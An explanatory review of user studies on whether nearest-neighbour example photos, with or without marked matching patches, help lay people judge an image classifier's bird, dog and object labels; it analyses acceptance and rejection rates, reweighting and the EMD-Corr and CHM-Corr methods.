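# Nearest-neighbour examples as explanations in AI-assisted image classification

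## How the experiments work

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photo to one category from a fixed list, such as bird species, dog breeds or household objects. Most are neural networks, which learn the categories from thousands of labelled photos, called training images. A network doesn't explain its answers, so researchers have tried several ways of explaining them. One is to show the user a few training images that the network represents in much the same way as the new photo. Much of the appeal is that users need no technical knowledge to look at photos. Users may catch a mistake when they notice that the examples differ from the new photo, but they may also accept a wrong answer because the examples look very similar to it. Since 2021, researchers have run a series of experiments, many using photos of birds, to find out which happens.

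### A single trial

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, designed a test that several later studies adopted. In one trial, the participant sees a photo of a bird, the AI's label "lorikeet", and a confidence score, which shows how sure the AI is of its label. Three training photos of lorikeets appear below. The participant answers yes or no to whether the label is right. The correct answer is no, because the bird is a bee-eater and lacks the blue and orange pattern visible in the three lorikeets.

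The input image is the photo being judged, and the predicted class is the category the AI gives as its first answer. Participants accept or reject the predicted class in what is called an accept-or-reject task, or, by some researchers, the distinction task. They never have to name the bird, so people who know nothing about birds can take part. However, a rejection doesn't show why the participant made it. One participant may reject "lorikeet" because the plumage is wrong and another out of a vague unease, and both get the same credit.

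In the 2021 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues recruited lay participants online and gave each one five practice questions with feedback, then forty questions without it. Ten of the forty were easy checks used to exclude people who were clicking at random, and the other thirty counted toward the results. Each participant saw one kind of explanation throughout, except for a comparison group that saw only the input image, the label and the confidence score.

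Before every question, all participants read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three sample photos of it, picked at random from those the network had classified correctly and with high confidence. The comparison group therefore also knew roughly what a lorikeet looks like. The experiment measures the effect of photos chosen for their similarity to the input image, beyond the effect of ordinary photos of the same class.

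### How the software finds a neighbour

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the output of the previous one into a new set of numbers. Early layers respond to simple shapes and colours, and later layers respond to combinations of them. Near the end of ResNet-50, a widely used network with fifty layers, the image's internal representation is a list of 2,048 numbers, or vector. The software computes this vector for the input image and every training image, then measures the distance between the input image's vector and each of the others. The training image with the closest vector is the nearest neighbour.

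Two distances are common. For vectors a and b with n numbers each, the L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

L2(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors:

cosine distance(a, b) = 1 − (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

In a made-up example, a network describes each image with only three numbers. The input image has the vector (2, 1, 0), and three training images show terns, which are slender seabirds.

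| Training image | Vector | L2 distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspian tern, photo 1 | (4, 2, 0) | 2.24 | 0.00 |
| Elegant tern | (2, 0, 1) | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Caspian tern, photo 2 | (0, 1, 3) | 3.61 | 0.86 |

For the elegant tern the differences are 0, 1 and −1. Their squares add up to 2, so its L2 distance from the input is the square root of 2, about 1.41, and it is the nearest neighbour by that measure. By cosine distance the nearest neighbour is the first Caspian tern, because its vector is exactly twice the input's and so points in the same direction. The two measures disagree only because the vectors differ in length. If the software first rescales every vector to length one, the squared L2 distance is always twice the cosine distance, so both measures give the same ranking.

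With either formula, a neighbour can be close for reasons unrelated to the bird, because the vector describes the whole photo, including the background. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) gives the example of an ibex against a cloudy blue sky. A classifier that relied on whole-image similarity labelled it "parachute" because its training photos of parachutes had the same kind of sky.

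### Which photos the participant gets to see

Suppose the AI has labelled the tern in the invented example as a Caspian tern. An L2 search of the whole training set ranks the elegant tern first. A search of only the predicted class returns the two Caspian terns, so the participant never learns that the closest match belonged to another species. The 2021 experiment used predicted-class examples, and they became the usual choice. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) illustrate the risk with a real bird that a classifier wrongly labelled "Caspian tern". The label looks plausible when the bird appears next to photos of Caspian terns only. They instead take one photo from each of several likely classes.

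Designs also differ in whether the neighbours help determine the AI's label. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training images closest to the input and chooses the most common class among them. The 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues included one that searched the whole training set by cosine distance with k = 20. Its confidence score was the winning class's share of the votes, so two votes out of twenty appeared as 10%. On bird photos it was right 85.46% of the time, against 85.83% for an ordinary network with the same internal representations, so letting the neighbours decide reduced accuracy only slightly. Participants saw at most five photos, all from the winning class, and votes for other species were reflected only in a lower confidence score.

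In the 2021 experiment, an ordinary network chose the label and the software then looked up similar photos. Nguyen and colleagues object that after-the-fact ("post-hoc") explanations can misrepresent how the AI reached its answer. That is a serious fault if the user wants to understand the AI, but it seems less serious if they only want to know whether the bird is a lorikeet, because a photo of a lorikeet shows what lorikeets look like however the network used it. Post-hoc examples also help the experimenter, because participants with and without examples can judge the same predictions by the same network. Two classifiers that decide differently make different mistakes, so their users end up judging different photos.

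The examples can be whole photos, or photos on which the software marks small patches that match patches in the input image. The marks show the user which details mattered. Some classifiers also learn a set of typical patches, called prototypes, for each class.

### From debugging tool to user test

Researchers used neighbours as explanations before these trials. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, credit Caruana and colleagues with the idea of explaining a network's prediction through the training examples it represents most similarly. They extended the comparison to every layer of the network. At each layer, their classifier finds the 75 nearest training images by cosine similarity. For each candidate class, it counts the neighbours across all layers that belong to other classes; a high count means the training data give the candidate little support. The candidate's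 score is the share of images in a separate labelled set whose counts are at least as high, and the class with the highest score becomes the prediction.

Papernot and McDaniel call that winning score credibility, and it falls when the training data contain nothing like the input. When they gave letters of the alphabet to a classifier trained on handwritten digits, its mean credibility was 6%, while the underlying network's ordinary confidence averaged 33%.

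They also argued that people can easily understand the neighbours, and gave an example. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photos in 1,000 categories, had given the label "basketball" to a picture of Barack Obama throwing an American football. The ten nearest photos in the basketball class showed seven black and three white players, with a ball of similar colour, often in the air near the top of the picture. When the researchers cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours changed to white tennis players on green lawns. They concluded that the ball had contributed to the "basketball" label, along with skin colour, which earlier researchers had blamed.

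Papernot and McDaniel's investigation is good, but they knew the label was wrong before they looked at the neighbours, whereas a participant in an accept-or-reject task doesn't know whether the label is right. Nguyen and colleagues say their 2021 study was the first to test whether neighbours looked up after the AI has classified an image help people and the AI classify images together.

### Birds and dogs

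Most of the experiments involve fine-grained classification, which means telling apart categories that look much alike. The standard dataset is CUB-200, described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011). Wah and colleagues collected the photos through Flickr searches and had online crowd workers filter them. The dataset has 11,788 photos of 200 species, with about 60 photos for most species. Researchers use 5,994 photos for training and 5,794 for testing. Wah and colleagues describe some species, including many sparrows, as "nearly visually indistinguishable, even for expert bird watchers". Photos of a single species can also differ a great deal, because the bird may be flying, swimming or half hidden behind a branch.

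Stanford Dogs, which has 20,580 photos of 120 breeds, poses the same difficulty. In *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*, Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues note that the basset hound and the bloodhound have similar faces but different colours, while the Japanese spaniel and the papillon have similar colours but different faces. Dogs of one breed also vary in age, pose and coat, and some wear clothes. A photo from the wrong breed can therefore resemble the input image more than many photos from the right breed do.

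Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, gave lay crowd workers and experienced birdwatchers quizzes with 30 to 40 possible species per question. On a 37-species quiz, pooling ten crowd workers' answers for each photo still gave the wrong species more than 30% of the time. One experienced birdwatcher was more accurate than ten pooled crowd workers. Everyone could browse a gallery of photos for each possible species, so access to examples was not enough to make novices competent judges. Choosing among 37 species is harder than answering yes or no, but both tasks depend on knowing which differences matter.

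Some of the reference labels are wrong. Bird experts who checked CUB-200 for Van Horn and colleagues found 494 errors, a little over 4% of the photos. Of these photos, 252 showed birds outside the dataset's 200 species, and 242 were labelled as the wrong one of the 200. The second kind of error can distort an accept-or-reject experiment, because an AI that names the true species is marked wrong, and so is a participant who agrees with it. Those 242 photos are about 2% of the set, and a classifier with 85.83% accuracy errs on about 14%. If the bad labels are spread evenly, up to one in seven of its recorded mistakes could be a correct answer. This limits how many "wrong" predictions even an expert would reject.

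Caltech, which hosts the data, warns that the test photos may overlap with the ImageNet photos that many networks are first trained on. An overlap would inflate the AI's measured accuracy. This matters less in the experiments with people, because the researchers usually fix how many right and wrong predictions each group sees.

### Two rates instead of one score

The percentage of yes-or-no answers a participant gets right combines two abilities, which can be measured separately. The correct acceptance rate is the share of the AI's right predictions that participants accept, and the correct rejection rate is the share of its wrong predictions that they reject. Over-reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, so if participants reject 40% of the wrong predictions, their over-reliance rate is 60%.

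The numbers below are invented. Three groups each judge 50 right and 50 wrong predictions.

| Group | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 60% |
| Examples that persuade | 45 of 50 (90%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 60% |
| Examples that raise doubt | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 60% |

Persuasive examples led people to accept five more of the AI's mistakes, while examples that raised doubt led them to catch ten more mistakes but also reject ten more correct answers. Overall accuracy stayed the same in both cases. It also depends on how often the AI errs in the experiment, because it is an average of people's accuracy on the AI's right and wrong predictions, weighted by the number of each.

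A participant who tossed a coin would score about 50% on both rates, so a correct rejection rate below 50% means that people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes than random answers would have. Someone who accepted everything would have a correct rejection rate of zero and score 100% on the other rate.

### Evidence or persuasion

Researchers have had reasons to expect either result. The lorikeet trial shows how neighbours could help. If the AI is wrong, even the best match in the predicted class will differ from the input image, which gives the participant a reason to reject the label. Nguyen and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as the reason neighbours could help with everyday categories, particularly where the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

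The retrieval method gives reason to expect the opposite. The software picks the photos in the predicted class that most resemble the input image, whether or not the prediction is right. When species or breeds look alike, a wrong class may well contain a photo that a lay person cannot tell from the input, and that photo then seems to confirm the prediction. Nguyen and colleagues noticed this problem with dogs, where neighbours often came from a breed almost identical to the true one. They also cite earlier work on text by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

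The effect of examples depends largely on whether the participant can see the difference between the input image and its neighbours, and knows whether it matters. A darker wing may separate two species, or it may be a shadow. If participants can interpret the difference, examples should raise the correct rejection rate without lowering the correct acceptance rate much. If they notice only the similarity, they should accept more predictions, both right and wrong. Examples could also make people more cautious in general, which would raise the correct rejection rate and lower the correct acceptance rate even if they were no better at telling the birds apart.

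## Dog breeds and everyday objects with three similar photos

The lorikeet trial comes from an experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues tested two kinds of photo. With a broad mix of objects and animals, people who saw three nearest neighbours judged the AI's labels more accurately than people who saw no explanation. The neighbour group did worse than the no-explanation group on dog breeds because it accepted more wrong labels. Yet a second calculation from the same dog experiment puts the neighbour group well ahead. The reversal comes from how often the AI is wrong in the experiment, a rate the researchers chose.

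### Five versions of the same question

The AI was ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. ResNet-34 picks the right category from ImageNet's 1,000 about 73% of the time. Those categories include the 120 breeds in Stanford Dogs, so the same network could be used for both tests. The accept-or-reject task, which the same research group later reused with birds, had 161 people judge ImageNet photos and 159 judge dogs.

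The comparison group saw only the input image, the label and the confidence score. Four other groups, each of about thirty people, also saw one of these:

- A GradCAM heatmap, which uses the network's last convolutional layer (the last one that still keeps track of position in the image) to colour the areas that raised the score of the predicted class.
- An Extremal Perturbation heatmap, for which software searches for the small set of pixels, between 2.5% and 20% of the image, that gives the predicted class the highest score.
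- A salient-object map, in which a separate program highlights the most prominent object in the photo. It takes no account of the classifier, so it tests whether a heatmap has to be about this particular AI to be useful.
- Three predicted-class examples, the nearest by L2 distance in the last convolutional layer. In a pilot study, neighbours from this layer had been more effective than neighbours from earlier ones.

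All five groups saw three random photos of the predicted class before each question, so seeing photos of the wrong class can't alone explain any harm from the neighbours.

The wording on the screens may have made the neighbours more persuasive. The instructions introduced the AI as a robot called Sam. In a practice question about a balloon, the neighbour group read that Sam had made this guess "because the correct label for these three images is balloon". But the software would have fetched three balloon images for any photo given that label, even if the label was wrong.

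### How the researchers chose the photos

For each test, Nguyen and colleagues used 450 photos: 150 that the AI labelled correctly, 150 that it labelled wrongly, and 150 adversarial images, which it also labelled wrongly. Adversarial images are photos altered to fool a classifier. Here, software changed the pixels in forty small steps to increase the network's error, and no pixel value could move by more than 16 on a scale of 255. A person still sees the same animal. The bee-eater labelled "lorikeet" was one of these images. Participants didn't know that the set contained altered photos.

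The researchers also sorted the unaltered photos into easy, medium and hard by the AI's confidence score. For easy photos, the score pointed to the right decision, with correct labels at 80% confidence or more and wrong labels at less than 30%. Hard photos were the reverse, with correct labels at low confidence and wrong labels at high confidence. Medium photos had scores between 40% and 60%. Each of the six combinations of difficulty and correctness contained fifty photos.

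This design gives every kind of photo enough answers to analyse, but it makes the AI look much less accurate than it is. The AI's label was wrong for two thirds of the photos, so a participant who accepted every label would have scored about 33%.

### Neighbours helped with ImageNet photos

On ImageNet, the neighbour group answered 76.08% of the questions correctly on average, and the comparison group, which saw no explanations, answered 72.44% correctly. The three heatmap groups scored between 72.06% and 73.85%. The neighbour group's lead over the GradCAM and salient-object map groups was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues do not report a significant lead over the comparison group, so that gain is less certain.

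For the unaltered photos, the appendix separates people's accuracy on right and wrong predictions:

| Group | Right accepted: ImageNet | Right accepted: dogs | Wrong rejected: ImageNet | Wrong rejected: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 85.62% | 75.14% | 60.80% | 41.71% |
| Three neighbours | 89.28% | 79.56% | 63.33% | 33.01% |
| GradCAM | 89.14% | 77.85% | 59.38% | 39.47% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.67% | 79.03% | 60.31% | 32.48% |
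| Salient-object map | 83.77% | 71.17% | 60.42% | 46.18% |

On ImageNet, the neighbour group had higher correct acceptance and correct rejection rates than the comparison group, as we would expect if the examples helped people tell right labels from wrong ones. The two groups said yes about equally often, in 63.56% of answers with the examples and 62.33% without. The neighbour group also rejected 75.07% of the labels on altered ImageNet photos, about four points more than the comparison group.

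The improvement on wrong labels came mostly from cases where the AI had low confidence. In those cases, the neighbour group rejected 88.60% of the AI's mistakes and the comparison group rejected 78.64%. At medium confidence, the neighbour group did slightly worse, 54.95% against 59.22%, but the researchers found that about 63% of the photos it misjudged at that level had debatable reference labels. One photo showed a large spider on its web, and its neighbours were very similar pictures. The reference label was "spider web", so people who accepted the AI's answer got no credit.

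### Neighbours hurt with dogs

On dogs, the neighbour group averaged 57.20% accuracy and the comparison group 61.71%, a statistically significant difference. Accuracy was similarly low with Extremal Perturbation (56.67%), but it was close to the comparison group's with GradCAM (60.56%) and the salient-object map (61.67%).

The table shows that, on the unaltered photos, people with neighbours accepted more of the right labels, but their correct rejection rate was 33.01%, compared with 41.71% for people without neighbours. Both rates are below the 50% expected from coin tosses. Overall, people with neighbours accepted 73.40% of the labels, and people without them accepted 66.67%. This is persuasion, as in the previous section's made-up table, except that here people lost more on the wrong predictions than they gained on the right ones.

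The altered photos made the overall result look worse. The published averages imply that the neighbour group rejected about 58% of the wrong labels on altered dog photos, and the comparison group about 68%. That gap accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference in overall accuracy. On the unaltered photos, the scores were 56.73% and 58.33%, only 1.6 points apart. Tampering matters where somebody has a reason to fool a classifier, but people taking ordinary dog photos are unlikely to encounter it.

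### How reweighting reverses the dog result

The experiment gave each of the six kinds of unaltered photo the same weight, but the kinds are far from equally common in the original dog photos, 70.93% of which the AI labels correctly with high confidence. To estimate how accurate people would be in ordinary use, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied a group's accuracy on each kind of photo by how common that kind is, then added the six results. They left out the altered photos, which have no natural frequency.

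The last column below shows how much each kind of photo adds to the neighbour group's lead, or takes away from it.

| AI's label and confidence | Share of dog photos | Comparison group correct | Neighbour group correct | Effect on the lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 80% or more | 70.93% | 86.67% | 97.46% | +7.65 |
| Right, 40–60% | 10.45% | 74.07% | 76.92% | +0.30 |
| Right, under 30% | 1.12% | 64.41% | 60.42% | −0.04 |
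| Wrong, under 30% | 3.20% | 66.96% | 56.00% | −0.35 |
| Wrong, 40–60% | 9.74% | 32.77% | 24.55% | −0.80 |
| Wrong, 80% or more | 4.56% | 25.86% | 18.75% | −0.32 |

For the top row, the neighbour group was 10.79 points more accurate, which adds 7.65 points (10.79 × 0.7093) to its overall lead. The weighted totals are 82.88% for the neighbour group and 76.45% for the comparison group. The neighbour group did worse on every kind of wrong label, by 7 to 11 points, but wrong labels make up only 17.5% of the photos. Its whole advantage comes from accepting more of the AI's right answers, nearly all of which the AI had given with high confidence.

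So the two dog results don't contradict each other. Suppose the AI labels 1,000 ordinary dog photos, 825 correctly and 175 wrongly. At the measured rates, people without neighbours would accept 699 of the right labels and reject 65 of the wrong ones. People with neighbours would accept 778 right labels and reject 50 wrong ones. With neighbours, then, people would accept 79 more right labels, but also 15 more wrong ones. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. If accepting a wrong label is more than about five times as bad as rejecting a right one, people would be better off without the neighbours.

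The weighted figures are also less precise than they look, because each percentage in the table comes from roughly a hundred answers and the top row carries over 70% of the weight. The calculation assumes that people would treat each kind of photo the same way if the AI were usually right. Participants had no feedback after the practice questions, so they may not have noticed how often the AI was wrong. But someone who used a reliable app for weeks might well reject fewer of its confident answers, with or without examples, and much of the benefit in the top row would then disappear.

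### Were people and the AI better than the AI alone?

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the groups with a simple automatic rule that accepts the AI's label if its confidence score reaches a fixed cut-off and otherwise rejects it. With the best cut-off for dogs, 50%, this rule made the right decision 81.14% of the time. Only the neighbour group's weighted score, 82.88%, was higher, which would make this a case of complementary performance.

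The comparison slightly understates the AI's accuracy, because the AI's score of 81.14% includes photos that the six kinds leave out. The researchers considered the omission minor, but it removes every photo with a confidence score from 30% to 40% or from 60% to 80%, which is 1,272 of the 5,810 available dog photos, or more than a fifth. Among the remaining photos, 82.50% of the AI's labels are right, so a person who accepted every label would score within half a point of the neighbour group. Using a cut-off of 40% would do better than either. A person would then accept the right labels with high or medium confidence and reject the wrong ones with low confidence, for a total of 70.93 + 10.45 + 3.20 = 84.58%. The dog experiment therefore gives little reason to think that people with neighbours improved on the AI alone.

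The ImageNet result holds up better against the same 40% cut-off, which would score 83.10% on the six kinds of ImageNet photo, compared with a weighted 84.79% for the comparison group and about 88.2% for the neighbour group. GradCAM users scored 88.77%, so the neighbours were no better than the best heatmap on unaltered photos at their ordinary frequencies. The neighbours' lead in the main ImageNet result depends on the experiment's large share of wrong and altered photos.

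### Why a similar breed hides the error

The researchers attribute the difference between the two tests to how much the predicted class resembles the true one. In the lorikeet trial, even the nearest lorikeets made the mistake clear, and the neighbours made it just as clear when the AI confused a grocery store with a horse cart. But when the AI labelled a collie as a Shetland sheepdog and an Eskimo dog as a malamute, a lay person could see hardly any difference between each dog and its neighbours.

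This also suggests why chosen photos could do more harm than random ones. Three random malamutes are likely to differ in pose, age and colouring, which leaves some room for doubt, while the three nearest are the ones most like the Eskimo dog.

Neighbours could also help people accept correct labels. Among ImageNet photos that the AI had labelled correctly but with low confidence, the neighbour group accepted 83.93% of the labels and the comparison group 75.51%. In one photo, an African hunting dog was partly hidden, and the neighbours showed the species in close-up. For another input image, the software found a training photo of the same man. Such a match strongly supports the label, but an ordinary user's photo will rarely have one that close in the training set.

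The explanation fits the rates, but the researchers arrived at it afterwards, by looking through photos that one group had judged correctly and others had not. They didn't vary the resemblance between classes while keeping everything else the same. The two tests also differed in what participants knew about the subject and how strictly the researchers screened them. ImageNet participants had to pass all ten attention checks, while dog participants had to pass only eight.

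Lack of knowledge is the obvious alternative explanation, but the data give it little support. Participants reported whether they already knew each class. When shown neighbours, they answered 56.35% of questions correctly for breeds they said they knew and 57.75% for unfamiliar breeds. But someone who knows what a malamute is may not be able to tell one from an Eskimo dog, so these results don't show how well a dog breeder would have done.

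Showing people examples that are typical of their class, instead of the closest ones, may reduce the problem. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), people who saw typical examples rated wrong predictions as less correct than people who saw the closest ones did, and rated right predictions about the same.

### Neighbours against heatmaps

GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation often highlighted a dog's whole face, which seemed a sensible region for the AI to use but didn't show which feature separated two breeds. Salient-object maps, which contain no information about the classifier, were less convincing because they covered the whole body or, in one case, irrelevant areas. People who saw these maps were more suspicious and rejected more labels, so they had the highest correct rejection rate on dogs, 46.18%, and the lowest correct acceptance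 rate, 71.17%.

The usual automatic tests also failed to identify the heatmaps that helped people. These tests check how well a heatmap matches a box someone drew around the object. The correlation between those scores and people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 no relationship. Other researchers have also had mixed results with heatmaps. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) includes an experiment on degraded images of digits in which heatmaps didn't make people more accurate.

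Nguyen and colleagues then repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.67%, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps averaged 68.00%. The gap was wider on unaltered photos (78.45% against 67.31%) than on altered ones (73.44% against 69.57%). With so few people, one or two weak participants could account for much of the difference. There was also no control group that worked without an explanation. The researchers who saw neighbours did about as well as the lay participants had, so there is no sign that technical knowledge made the examples more useful.

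At about the same time, *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) found heatmaps more useful than examples, but in a different task. Its 160 participants had to predict which of two labels the AI would give a photo. Some photos were natural adversarial images, which are real, unmodified photos that mislead classifiers. The examples were two photos from each candidate class. By the study's statistical model, a typical participant would correctly predict the AI's mistake on about 26% of the natural adversarial images with no explanation, 35% with examples and 49% with heatmaps. Both kinds of explanation made people worse at predicting the AI's correct answers, examples more so than heatmaps. An earlier experiment, reported in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), helps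 to explain these results. It found that people expect an AI to see what they see, and that examples and heatmaps together weaken this assumption. People in these experiments could often recognise the object themselves and had to work out whether the AI would go wrong, whereas someone who can't tell a malamute from an Eskimo dog has no answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

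## Bird identification with matching image patches

People who can't tell a malamute from an Eskimo dog might do better if the software showed them which parts of the two photos to compare. In their 2022 study, Nguyen and colleagues tried this by drawing coloured boxes around small patches of the input image and the matching patches in each neighbour. Each matched pair is a visual correspondence. In the example they publish with their code, boxes of the same colour link face to face and neck to neck.

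The boxes marking matching patches come from two new classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, which choose a label by comparing image patches. On birds, people who saw the boxes rejected more of the AI's mistakes than people who saw nearest neighbours without boxes, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. On everyday objects, people did best when they saw no explanation.

### From whole photos to patches

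Both classifiers extend the k-nearest-neighbour classifier that labelled an ibex "parachute" because of the sky behind it. They work in four steps:

1. The software finds the 50 training images closest to the input image, by cosine distance between whole-image vectors.
2. It divides every image into a grid of 7 × 7 patches. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer already has this layout, with a separate vector of 2,048 numbers for each of the 49 positions.
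3. It pairs patches in the input image with patches in each of the 50 training images, and scores each training image on its five best pairs.
4. It sorts the 50 images by that score, and the top 20 vote on the label.

As in the plain version, the confidence score is the winning class's share of the votes, and participants see five photos from that class, now with the matching patches marked.

Two images with 49 patches each have 2,401 possible patch pairs, too many for a person to check. Nguyen and colleagues report that using only five pairs reduced EMD-Corr's accuracy on the CUB-200 test photos slightly, from 85.42% with all pairs to 84.98%. CHM-Corr labelled 83.28% correctly. Both were slightly less accurate than the plain k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which scored 85.46%.

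The patches helped more with unusual images. Both new classifiers recognised the ibex. The researchers also added a small disc, designed to make classifiers answer "toaster", to a photo of a hen. The disc fooled the plain version, but both new classifiers still recognised the hen. On 5,000 drawings of ImageNet categories, CHM-Corr was right on 25.28% and the plain version on 23.92%. But comparing patches is slow. CHM-Corr's second stage took almost seven seconds per bird photo on a powerful graphics processor, while ResNet-50 could classify about a hundred photos per second.

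### How EMD-Corr matches patches

The Earth Mover's Distance measures the least work needed to turn one pile of earth into another. Here the piles are the two images. Each patch holds some of the earth, and moving earth between two patches costs more if they look different. The software looks for the flows fᵢⱼ, the amounts moved from patch i of the input image to patch j of the training image, that minimise

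cost = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the cosine distance between the two patches' vectors. No flow can be negative, and all the flows add up to 1. The amount of earth in each patch is its weight. The weights come from a map of how strongly each part of one image relates to the other image, so that a bird's head can count for more than the leaves around it. This matters a good deal: when the researchers gave all patches equal weight, accuracy on birds fell to 79.72%.

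In a made-up example, each image has only three patches. The rows are patches of the input image, and the columns are patches of a training image. The weights are in brackets, and the other numbers are the distances dᵢⱼ.

| | Head (0.4) | Wing (0.4) | Sky (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head (0.5) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Wing (0.3) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Branch (0.2) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The optimal plan moves 0.4 from head to head and 0.3 from wing to wing. The input's head has 0.1 left over, which goes to the other bird's wing, and the branch's 0.2 goes to the sky. The total cost is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26.

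EMD-Corr then keeps only the five pairs with the largest flows and adds up their costs. If it kept two in this example, they would be head–head and wing–wing, and the distance would be 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10. The branch and the sky would no longer affect the ranking, and the user would see boxes around the two heads and the two wings.

### How CHM-Corr matches patches

The EMD-Corr formula does not use a patch's position in the photo, so a brown patch of wing can match a brown patch of tail if their vectors are close enough. CHM-Corr uses position as well as the vectors. It matches patches first, then measures how similar the matched patches are.

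For the first part, it uses the matching network from *Convolutional Hough Matching Networks* (Min and Cho, 2021). The network compares every location in one image with every location in the other, producing many candidate matches. Nearby candidates then vote for one another. For example, if the beaks in the input image and the training photo seem to match, and the eyes next to them seem to match with about the same shift and change of size, the two matches support each other. A twig that happens to look like a beak gets less support, because the area around it doesn't match. The network learns how much each vote should count, and Min and Cho found that it gave the most weight to close neighbours that had moved in nearly the same way.

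CHM-Corr uses the network to match the centre of each of the input image's 49 patches to a point in the training image. It discards patches that contribute little to the overall resemblance, which should remove much of the background. It then computes the cosine similarity of the ResNet-50 vectors for each remaining pair and averages the five highest values to score the training image.

Because both classifiers keep only the best-matching pairs, they can miss the feature that separates two species. CHM-Corr labelled a pelagic cormorant as a red-faced cormorant when none of its five pairs included the bird's face. A variant that compared five hand-picked points on the bird's body made a similar error, mistaking a white-necked raven for a common raven because none of the points fell on the white feathers.

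### Six groups of birdwatching novices

Nguyen and colleagues ran the accept-or-reject task on ImageNet photos and on CUB-200 bird photos, with about 60 people per group for each dataset. They trained the participants, screened them with clear cases such as a correctly labelled painted bunting, then tested them on a set in which half of the AI's labels were wrong. Each group made roughly 1,800 judgements about birds.

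One group saw ResNet-50's labels with no explanation. A second saw five plain neighbours from the k-nearest-neighbour classifier. Two groups saw neighbours with patch boxes, one from EMD-Corr and the other from CHM-Corr. The last two saw the same neighbours without the boxes.

All six groups also saw the confidence score and six reference photos of the predicted species, so even the no-explanation group could compare the bird with real examples. People shown plain neighbours had eleven photos of the predicted species. Comparing the groups therefore shows only what the neighbours or boxes added to the six reference photos.

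| What people saw, birds | Wrong rejected | Right accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41.22% | 89.78% | 65.50% |
| Plain neighbours | 33.22% | 96.27% | 64.75% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 35.37% | 92.88% | 64.12% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 50.34% | 84.94% | 67.64% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 38.78% | 92.67% | 65.72% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 53.45% | 85.99% | 69.72% |

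With this many judgements, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about three points in overall accuracy. CHM-Corr's lead of 4.22 points over no explanation is larger than that, but EMD-Corr's lead of 2.14 points is not.

The two separate rates differ much more. Plain neighbours made wrong labels more convincing, as they had with dogs in 2021. People who saw them accepted 66.78% of the AI's wrong labels (the over-reliance rate) and nearly all of its correct ones. They accepted 81.53% of all labels, right and wrong. In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues later mistakenly quoted that figure as the rate at which people accepted wrong bird labels.

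CHM-Corr users rejected 53.45% of incorrect predictions, only slightly more than the 50% expected from random guessing, but 20 percentage points more than users shown plain nearest neighbours.

### The effect of the boxes alone

The hidden-box groups make the experiment much stronger. Participants who saw CHM-Corr's neighbours without boxes had the same kind of photos, labels and confidence scores as those who saw them with boxes, so the boxes are the only planned difference.

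Showing the boxes raised the correct rejection rate by 14.67 points for CHM-Corr and 14.97 points for EMD-Corr, but lowered the correct acceptance rate by 6.68 and 7.94 points respectively. The two methods match patches quite differently, so their similar effects are unlikely to be a fluke. With both methods, people also accepted the AI's answer about 11 points less often, so some of the extra rejections may reflect general caution rather than a better ability to spot the AI's mistakes.

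Most of the improvement over plain neighbours came from marking the matching patches with boxes. Without the boxes, the correct rejection rate was 35.37% with EMD-Corr's re-ranked photos and 38.78% with CHM-Corr's, compared with 33.22% with plain neighbours.

Whether that improvement is useful depends on how often the AI is wrong, as it did with dogs. If CHM-Corr labels 1,000 ordinary bird photos, about 833 labels will be right and 167 wrong. At the measured rates, people without the boxes would catch 65 of the mistakes and accept 772 of the right labels. People with the boxes would catch 89 mistakes and accept 716 right labels. They would catch 24 more mistakes but reject 56 more right labels, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong label is more than about 2.3 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

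The same calculation changes the ranking of the six groups. If each classifier were right as often as it is on the ordinary test photos, people with plain neighbours would have the highest accuracy, about 87.1%. People with no explanation would score 82.9%. CHM-Corr users would score 80.5%, less than the 83.28% they would get by accepting every CHM-Corr label. Plain neighbours do well here, as in the dog experiment, because people who see them are more likely to accept the AI's answers, most of which are right.

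### Different classifiers, different mistakes

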